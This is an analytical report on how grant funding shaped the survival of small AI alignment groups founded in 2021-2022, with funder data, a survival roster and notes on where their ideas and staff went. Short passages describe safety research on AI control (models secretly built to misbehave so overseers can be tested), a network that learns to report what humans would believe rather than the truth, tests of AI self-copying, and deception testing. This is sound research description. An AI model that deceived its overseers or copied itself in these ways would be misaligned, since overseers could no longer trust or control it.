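Some funders now specialize in such companies or include them among their grants. Esben Kran's company, Seldon, runs an accelerator for AI security startups, a short program that gives them money and advice. Macroscopic Ventures makes grants as well as investments. A funder like this can accept a lower return if it thinks the work is valuable, so it puts less pressure on companies to grow than an ordinary venture fund does.

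Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. That is five times what Conjecture is known to have raised in 2022. Interpretability is much closer to alignment research than transcription is, so the investment shows that investors will now back a company whose product is a safety method.

The newer companies' funding does not show that customers will pay for research on the most dangerous systems. Conjecture also had famous backers and a large first round, and its difficulties began when it had to find buyers. Most of the newer companies are too young to have reached that point. Better evidence would be a company that earns a profit from monitoring or interpretability and spends part of it every year on problems no customer has asked it to solve.

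## How a few grantmakers decided which groups lasted

Groups that took no money from investors depended on grants, which usually lasted about a year. Only a few funders made grants large enough to pay a small team, so a group that lost one of them had few others to apply to. In November 2022, the collapse of FTX removed one of these funders within days.

### From application to payroll

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* shows how long a group may have to wait for a grant. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and the fund expected to announce its decisions in September and pay by the end of the year. A team of four that costs $40,000 a month would have to plan around those dates.

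1. In December, the team receives $480,000, enough for one year, and hires its staff.
2. By late April it has to apply for its next grant, although it has worked for only four months and may have no results.
3. In September it learns the decision. If the fund accepts, the new money arrives just as the old money runs out.
4. If the fund refuses, the team has about three months to find another funder, whose own process may take longer than that.

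Staff bear much of the risk of uncertain funding. They know when the money will end, and those who can most easily find other jobs have the most reason to leave early. If a renewal comes late, the group may have enough money to continue but may have lost the researchers whose work earned the grant.

The fund tries to help by making small early payments called speculation grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval. An application normally needs one to enter the main round. The Prague group's speculation grant in 2025 was $30,000, less than a month's costs for the team in the example.

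Other funders were less predictable. In a comment under the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its April 2023 grants, one applicant complained that they had written twice in four months and received no answer. The fund apologized for missing the emails.

A group also cannot easily replace one funder with another. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, puts the median AI safety grant at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. A $25,000 grant would pay the team of four for less than three weeks.

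### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The fund's method, the S-process, relies on a panel of advisers called recommenders. Each recommender states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at each level of funding (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Software then has the recommenders take turns giving money to the applicant for whom they think the next dollar would be most valuable. They discuss the results and revise their estimates before the final calculation.

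Suppose Ana and Ben have $400,000 to divide between a theory group and a training program, and they take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. The table shows how many points each of them gives each successive payment.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: theory group | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana: training program | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
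| Ben: training program | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to the theory group, and Ben gives $100,000 to the training program. On her next turn, Ana rates a second payment to the theory group at 7 points and a second payment to the training program at 4, so she chooses theory again. Ben chooses training again, and each applicant ends up with $200,000. If Ana had another turn, she would switch to the training program, because she rates a third payment there at 3 points and a third payment to the theory group at 2.

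If Ana and Ben averaged their points instead, the training program would get $300,000 and the theory group $100,000. If both had to approve every grant, the theory group would get nothing. The S-process therefore protects ideas with one strong supporter, as the fund intends. But if the fund replaced Ana with someone who shared Ben's views, the training program would get all the money.

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. Since 2024 the fund has had a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, one for freedom and one for fairness, with three recommenders each. It has also added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's estimates, which determined about 10% of the recommended money in 2025.

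The amounts recommended for four groups from this wave varied greatly from round to round. The 2023 figures include Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program whose largest donor was also Tallinn.

| Group | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $243,500 | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Not listed | $538,000 | Not listed |
| Apart Research | Not listed | $294,000 | Not listed |
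| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |

The lists do not show who applied, so a group missing from them may not have asked for money. In 2025 the Prague group got $689,000 from the freedom track and only $17,000 from the main track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). At least two of the three freedom recommenders had also served the year before, when that track gave the group $12,000. The increase may reflect a change in their taste, but the track also recommended about four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, and the group had recently published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The group could collect $306,000 of its award only if other donors contributed.

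Most of the AI Objectives Institute's 2024 grant came from the fairness track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $419,000 from that track, $119,000 from the simulated average and nothing from the main or freedom tracks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had objected to the institute on political grounds, was a freedom recommender that year, but he could not veto the grant under this system. Deger Turan, who had led the institute, was a main-track recommender, and recommenders may not fund an organization in which they have a conflict of interest.

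Andrew Critch, who runs Encultured, designed the S-process and advises the fund as a volunteer for about two hours a week. Encultured does not appear in these three lists, but the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity he founded, received recommendations of $60,000 in 2023 and $126,000 in 2024 for general support. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summary of funders from summer 2026, includes AI healthcare technology, which is now Encultured's business, among Tallinn's current priorities. There is no sign that Critch steered money to either organization, but in such a small field, people who know enough to judge applications often know the applicants.

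### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched in late February 2022 and gave money away unusually fast. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund's support for AI safety had reached $32 million by August. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million across all its causes that year.

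Much of this speed came from more than 100 "regrantors", people outside the staff with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. They proposed grants, and the staff usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors chose to support two of the Center for AI Safety's early projects, with up to $490,000 for its summer course and the prize money for its trojan contest.

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already planned their year around that money.

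People who had already received their money did not know whether they could keep it. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* explains that a bankrupt company can demand the return of payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. In early February 2023, FTX asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month. Older payments were not necessarily safe either. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organizations, later repaid all $26,786,503 it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*.

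FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and focused first on the larger ones, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. An individual with a small grant was therefore probably in less danger than an organization, but the uncertainty made it hard for either to spend the money.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who were still owed money or who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans and supported organizations separately. But it said it would have to raise its standards for new grants, partly because more people were seeking support. FTX's collapse therefore also made money harder to get for groups that had never taken any from FTX.

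### More money, but fewer options for small groups

In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of this total directly and some of the rest indirectly, because it gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year, equal to nearly half of what that fund granted across all its causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended about $760,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023. Because of this overlap, an applicant to all three had fewer independent chances of funding than it seemed.

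The Long-Term Future Fund put some applications on hold in 2023. By summer 2026 it was in what the bulletin calls a transitional period, had not published a payout report for a long time, and might pay grants late. It appeared to be giving about $3 million a year, compared with the $8.4 million it had planned to spend in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving also rose and fell. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totaling about $19 million in 2021, $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. In 2025 the fund expected to distribute about $35 million.

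The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much the main funders gave for AI safety in 2025 and how much they planned to give in 2026. The average grant is each funder's 2025 total divided by its number of grants, where the bulletin gives that number.

| Funder | 2025 | Average grant in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
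| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | None | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $26,000 | $6 million |

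Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the 2025 total in this table. Its expected share for 2026 is about 56%, even though it planned to more than double its giving. Both shares are approximate because some money passes from one funder to another and is counted twice. The bulletin defines AI safety more broadly than the 2023 estimates do, so the growth since then is probably smaller than it looks.

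In 2025, the year Apart almost closed, small groups were therefore short of funders that accepted unsolicited applications and made grants of a few hundred thousand dollars, though there was no general shortage of money. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and its average grant was far larger than most small groups' budgets. Manifund, an online platform where anyone can see the grants, can pay within days, but its average grant would not cover a team for long. The AI Safety Fund became an uncertain option in June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, which had managed it, announced that it was winding down. The fund had more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

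Some of the new funders should shorten the wait. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, uses the S-process but plans four rounds a year, and allowed two months between the first deadline and its recommendations. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so applicants get another chance at funding but remain almost as dependent on the same donors.

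Other new money depends on the success of AI companies. Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's main funder, invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. These funders make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn. But if the companies' shares fell, funding for research on the dangers of their products could fall too. A foundation that owns part of a company is also in an awkward position when it funds the company's critics.

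### Did the funders choose well?

Critics of this concentration of funding fear that researchers will abandon good but unfashionable ideas because a few grantmakers dislike them. A group that loses its funding cannot produce the results that might have changed the grantmakers' minds, and other founders learn to propose whatever currently attracts grants. Coefficient Giving has described its share of the field's funding as concentrated and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

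Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety support this worry. About two-thirds of the $28 million it gave for such work in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, while its funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. Good tests of AI systems are valuable, but a group working on a theory of composite agents could hardly compete for that money. The Prague group's awards also fell to about a quarter of their earlier size and then grew elevenfold, all within two years, though the quality of its work probably did not change that much.

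Dependence on one funder may also discourage criticism. Someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organizations, commented under the Future Fund's resignation letter that the institute had often publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. The commenter did not think this had reduced the institute's chances of further support. But a well-known institute can take that risk more easily than a group whose only grant is about to end.

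Defenders of the funders reply that weak projects should end, since every renewal uses money that could start something better. They also think experienced grantmakers can recognize weak projects more reliably than a crowd. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trouble finding suitable projects in 2024 supports this view, although its criteria may have been too narrow.

The Future Fund's open call is better evidence, because anyone could apply and it drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69, or 4%. It had hoped to find founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested it came from people already working on its priorities or involved in effective altruism. The staff thought their other methods produced more than twice as much value as the open call for the time they spent.

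Small donors are not much of an alternative. A pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy received $1.5 million from 2,171 of them in 2025, less than half a percent of Coefficient Giving's total. Longview's grantmakers, not the donors, chose the projects.

The regrantors did better than the open call. The Future Fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrantors' projects. They would also have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantors' opinions special weight. This is a good argument for letting many well-informed people choose grants independently, which differs from both a single large funder and a public vote. But the staff were judging by their own taste after only a few months, before most of the projects had produced anything.

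The Survival and Flourishing Fund's data could be used to test this more rigorously, because its recommenders' estimates show which applicants had one enthusiastic supporter and which had moderate support from everyone. Researchers not involved in the grants could compare what these groups had achieved after five years, without knowing their scores. If, say, 10 out of 50 groups with a single strong supporter had produced work that others used, compared with 5 out of 50 with broad support, then funders that look for agreement would be missing some of the best projects. The opposite result would favor the funders' defenders, at least if the groups had received similar amounts of money.

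Applicants who got nothing are harder to study. A group that closed after a refusal might have done well with the money, while one that survived on other grants was probably stronger than most. The Future Fund had begun an experiment that would have avoided part of this problem. It randomly gave some people their own budgets and let others only recommend grants, so it could have compared the projects the two sets of people chose. It planned a systematic review after the trial ended in October 2022, but FTX collapsed the following month, and there is no sign that anyone completed the comparison.

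## How many of the groups survived

At least 13 small alignment groups started in 2021 or 2022. Eight were still working on their founding purpose at the end of 2025 or later. One had turned to other work, two had closed, and the fate of the other two is unclear.

### The roster

To count, a group had to start or announce itself in 2021 or 2022, give alignment as its main purpose, and have fewer than about 25 staff in 2022. Researchers working alone and programs run by another organization in the field did not count.

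A list made from memory would miss groups that disappeared, so this one starts with the table in Larsen and Lifland's August 2022 survey. Eight groups in the table qualify. The list excludes Anthropic, which was too large, and most university labs, because the survey gives no start dates for them. The survey's text also mentions the Cooperative AI Foundation and PIBBSS, a fellowship for scientists from other fields. The AI Objectives Institute, the Prague group and Apart Research have no entry in the survey but meet the same criteria.

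Many of the verdicts rely on the "Shallow reviews", yearly surveys of technical safety research. Gavin, a researcher who had worked with the Prague group, PIBBSS and Team Shard, compiled the first with colleagues in November 2023. The later ones are *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). In the table, "pivoted" means a group still exists but mainly does something else.

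| Group | Start | Staff in 2022 | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | April 2021 | 3 | Survived | Its line of research in Arb Research's review, December 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | May 2021 | 3 | Survived | Its notice of a new chief executive, 2026 |
| Redwood Research | By September 2021 | 12–15 | Survived | Arb Research, December 2025 |
| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | 7 (in 2023) | Unclear | No dated sign of staff or projects in late 2026 |
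| Aligned AI | February 2022 | 2–5 | Unclear | Active in November 2025, but a founder sought money for a new organization in August 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | About March 2022 | 7–10 | Survived | Arb Research, December 2025 |
| Conjecture | March 2022 | About 20 | Dissolved | Connor Leahy's announcement, March 2026 |
| Team Shard | Spring 2022 | 4–6 | Dissolved | No entry in the 2025 review, and a leading member at Google DeepMind |
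| FAR AI | July 2022 | About 9 | Survived | Arb Research, December 2025 |
| Encultured AI | August 2022 | About 3 | Pivoted | Its form for patients and clinicians |
| PIBBSS | 2022 | Unknown | Survived | An offer of help from its alumni, December 2025 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | 2022 | 4 (in 2023) | Survived | Its 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Apart Research | 2022 | 1–10 (in 2024) | Survived | Its hackathon planned for December 2026 |

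Much of this evidence dates from late 2025, so a group that closed quietly in 2026 would still appear to have survived. The reviews can also miss trouble. In December 2025 Arb Research knew of no public research from Conjecture that year but described the company as otherwise active, and three months later Leahy announced its end.

### How the shares change

Of the 13 groups, eight survived (62%), two dissolved (15%) and two are unclear (15%). Encultured, counted separately, makes up the remaining 8%. With so few groups, moving one borderline case to another category would change both categories' shares by almost eight percentage points.

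| Change to the count | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Both unclear groups survived | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Leave out Team Shard, which was an informal team | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Add three programs inside other organizations | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Add Orthogonal, which announced itself in 2023 | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Keep only the groups in the 2022 survey's table | 4 of 8 | 50% |

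The three programs are Refine, which closed; MATS, which began as a program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative; and a team that studies AI incentives with causal models. The Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind shared that team. The institute has closed, but Arb Research lists the team among Google DeepMind's safety groups.

The last row is the most worrying. Half of the groups in the 2022 table survived, compared with four of the five found elsewhere. This difference could easily be chance, but it is also what we would expect if people remember the groups that lasted and forget the others. A group that started in early 2021 and closed within a year might not appear on any list.

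Legal form divides the groups more sharply than any of these changes. None of the three companies, Aligned AI, Conjecture and Encultured, counts as a survivor, while eight of the other ten groups do. If survival were unrelated to being a company, all eight survivors would be among the other ten groups only about 3.5% of the time. Companies are freer than charities to switch to whatever sells, as Encultured did. Charities can also survive without results for as long as a funder believes in them, so their survival shows their donors' patience rather than better research.

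### Four groups that lasted

FAR AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. In 2022 it planned to lend a shared team of engineers, junior scientists and writers to outside researchers with neglected ideas, and to invest more in the ideas that worked. Its early projects included attacks on game-playing systems stronger than the best human players, and a prize for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. After a quick look, Lifland doubted the prize would be directly useful but thought it might attract people to the field.

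By 2024 FAR had about 25 staff and was known mainly for its own research on making AI systems harder to exploit. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes FAR's niche as work too big for a university group but awkward for a large laboratory, such as exposing embarrassing flaws in the newest models. The review counts $10.3 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, about as much as Conjecture is known to have raised from investors in 2022, but FAR's donors did not need it to find a product. Money alone does not explain which groups lasted, since Apart also survived and the review counts only $643,500 for it over the same two years.

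Redwood Research survived by giving up its first research program. In 2022 it was training a language model to continue stories without describing anyone getting hurt, as practice for making an AI avoid one kind of behavior with extreme reliability. By late 2023 Gavin called that work defunct, and Redwood had moved to "control", the study of whether developers' safeguards would stop an AI that may be working against them. In a test, researchers secretly replace the AI with one they have built to misbehave and see whether the overseers catch it before a simulated catastrophe.

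Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center worked on getting an AI to report what it has worked out. For example, one network might predict whether a vault is secure, while a second answers questions about those predictions. If people train the second network only on cases they can check, it may learn to give the answer that a person watching the security cameras would believe, even when the first network has detected that a thief tampered with the cameras. Larsen considered this among the most promising approaches, but was not sure a solution existed even in theory.

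The Alignment Research Center continued after its founder, Paul Christiano, moved into government. The 2024 review lists Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and still includes the center's theoretical work. Its researchers are now trying to explain a network's behavior mathematically, well enough to predict rare failures. The center's evaluation team, which had about 13 people in 2023, became the independent nonprofit METR.

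PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, invites natural and social scientists to work on questions about AI. Its founders thought people who study brains, ecosystems or institutions already know something about intelligent behavior. In 2022 Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, credited PIBBSS with bringing together a more varied group than other programs had, but said it too had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. In 2023 Gavin welcomed its fellows as a new type of contributor.

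### Refine, Team Shard and Orthogonal

Refine, Conjecture's incubator, was meant to produce researchers with radically new approaches to alignment. Five people took part in 2022. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi reported that the program had succeeded with none of them.

Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the program. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

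Shimi blamed the program's design. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant lacked at least one trait that he thought an independent researcher needed, such as the ability to generate ideas or to tolerate the hardships of working alone. He had also spent much of the program discussing his own ideas and commenting on the participants', when they first needed a brief overview of the field and practice in finding flaws in its arguments.

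He could have fixed these problems in a second round, but he decided that the aim itself left the hard questions to the next generation. MATS was already training new researchers well, and he wanted to work on the questions directly with his team at Conjecture, which studied how to do alignment research. Three months later, Conjecture replaced its research program.

None of Refine's five participants founded a truly new approach, but that is a weak reason to reject the idea behind the program. If one in ten such people did so, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce no new approach 59% of the time. Shimi also judged the program only weeks after it ended. His better reason for stopping was that he preferred other work and other people were willing to train newcomers.

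Team Shard was an informal group that formed around Alex Turner and Quintin Pope. Its members started from the fact that people do not simply pursue the reward signals in their brains. For example, a child may learn to love dogs because playing with them is rewarding, but as an adult still want the dog to be well, and refuse a drug that gave the same pleasure while the dog starved. The team thought training might similarly give an AI many partial values, or "shards", that compete to influence what it does. In the team's view, developers should therefore ask which training produces which values instead of looking for a reward that would be safe for an AI to maximize.

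Lifland did not accept much of the theory but liked the experiments it inspired. In 2023 about four people were working on the theory. The 2024 review listed only its "descendents", and the 2025 review has no heading for it. There is no sign that anyone announced the team's end, which is unsurprising because it had no formal organization to close.

Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, is not on the roster because it announced itself in spring 2023. Tamsin Leake, its co-founder and head of research, wanted to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. It would contain no human concepts, so that changes in the AI's picture of the world could not break it. Armstrong's plan at Aligned AI was instead to extend human concepts as that picture changed.

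Orthogonal's best candidate for a formal goal was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person receives a question at the start of a fixed period and records an answer at the end. The mathematics then has to define what that person would have recorded if the question had been different. An ideal AI could use those imagined answers to work out its goal. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) explains that the second half of the plan was to design an AI that takes such a goal and acts on it.

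Orthogonal expected significant progress within "months to years". It had about three people and at least $438,000 in funding, and its listed backer was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its research agenda, QACI, had a heading in the 2024 review but not in the 2025 one, and it is unclear whether the organization still exists.

### A comparison with new businesses

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about half of new American business establishments are still open after five years. The Office for National Statistics puts the figure for new British businesses at about 40%.

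These statistics count a business as alive whatever it sells, so Encultured counts as a survivor here. Nine of the 13 alignment groups (69%) therefore survived, or 11 (85%) if the two unclear groups still exist. If each group had the same even chance of surviving as an American business, nine or more would survive about 13% of the time, and 11 or more about 1% of the time. The groups probably did better than ordinary businesses, but how much better depends on whether Aligned AI and the AI Objectives Institute still exist.

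The comparison is rough for several other reasons. The youngest groups are little more than four years old and have had less time to fail. Official registers include nearly every business that opens, even one that closes within months, while the roster includes only groups that someone noticed. The roster also includes Team Shard, which would never have appeared in a register.

Most of the groups also depended on a few funders and would close if those funders said no, whereas a café depends on its customers. A productive group can therefore close, as Apart nearly did in 2025, while an unproductive one stays open. A closer comparison would count how many of the young charities that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2022 for work unrelated to AI still operate. These charities would have faced the same funder in the same years.

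### Ideas that outlived their organizations

The Shallow reviews sort the field by line of research as well as by organization, so readers can follow an idea after the group working on it no longer exists. The table compares estimates of how many people worked on each idea in 2023 with the number of papers, posts and other outputs listed for it in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

| Idea | Associated group | People in 2023 | In the 2025 review |
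|---|---|---|---|
| Concept extrapolation | Aligned AI | About 4 | No entry, but one related paper |
| Cognitive emulation | Conjecture | About 11 | No public output |
| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture, early on | No separate estimate | 44 outputs |
| Shard theory | Team Shard | 4 | No entry |
| Activation engineering | Members of Team Shard, among others | About 20 | 15 outputs |
| Control | Redwood Research | About 10 | 22 outputs |
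| Hierarchical agency | Alignment of Complex Systems | 4 | Part of a wider topic with 13 outputs |
| QACI | Orthogonal | About 3 | No entry |

Activation engineering means changing the numbers inside a running model to steer its behavior, for example toward honesty. Researchers can try it on existing models without accepting a founder's whole theory, and the same is true of sparse autoencoders and control. All three spread well beyond the groups associated with them. Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control alongside Redwood, so control research would probably continue if Redwood closed. Shard theory and QACI faded, and they were much harder for others to take up.

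The related paper on concept extrapolation, by Oliver Daniels and colleagues, has in its title the name ACE, which Aligned AI gave to the algorithm it used on CoinRun. The review lists Armstrong among the researchers on that topic. At least part of a once-proprietary method therefore seems to have been published, regardless of what happened to the company.

A large number of outputs does not prove that an idea works. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. The reviews grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 800 in 2025, partly because the reviewers searched harder. According to their *Methodology*, the field was growing by only about 20% a year. The headings in the 2025 edition also rely less on founders' names and more on types of solution, so an idea can lose its heading and still have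 some supporters.

The reviewers admit that they mostly cover work that is easy to turn into a paper, which puts theory at a disadvantage. They also make mistakes about which projects have ended. The 2024 edition put the Prague group's research on interactions between language models in its "graveyard", but the group's journal article on AI–AI bias appeared in 2025.

### Where the people went

Most of the people who can be traced through the reviews stayed in AI safety. Turner moved to Google DeepMind, where his 2025 work included steering the company's Gemini models. By late 2023, Pope was studying how a model's behavior drifts when it learns from text generated by earlier models.

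Conjecture's staff spread further. Lee Sharkey went to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Sid Black later worked on British government-funded tests of whether an AI could copy itself to other computers. By late 2023 janus was listed on a project called cyborgism, which aimed to make alignment researchers more productive by having them work closely with language models.

One of Refine's participants, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was at Timaeus a year later. Timaeus looks for sudden changes in a network's structure during training, using mathematics that few alignment researchers had tried. Refine was meant to produce unusual approaches of roughly this kind, though it may have had little to do with this one.

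These cases suggest that when an organization closes, some of its staff stay in the field. But the reviews list only people who are still active, mostly founders and lead authors. An engineer who left Conjecture for an ordinary software job in 2026 would not appear in any of them.
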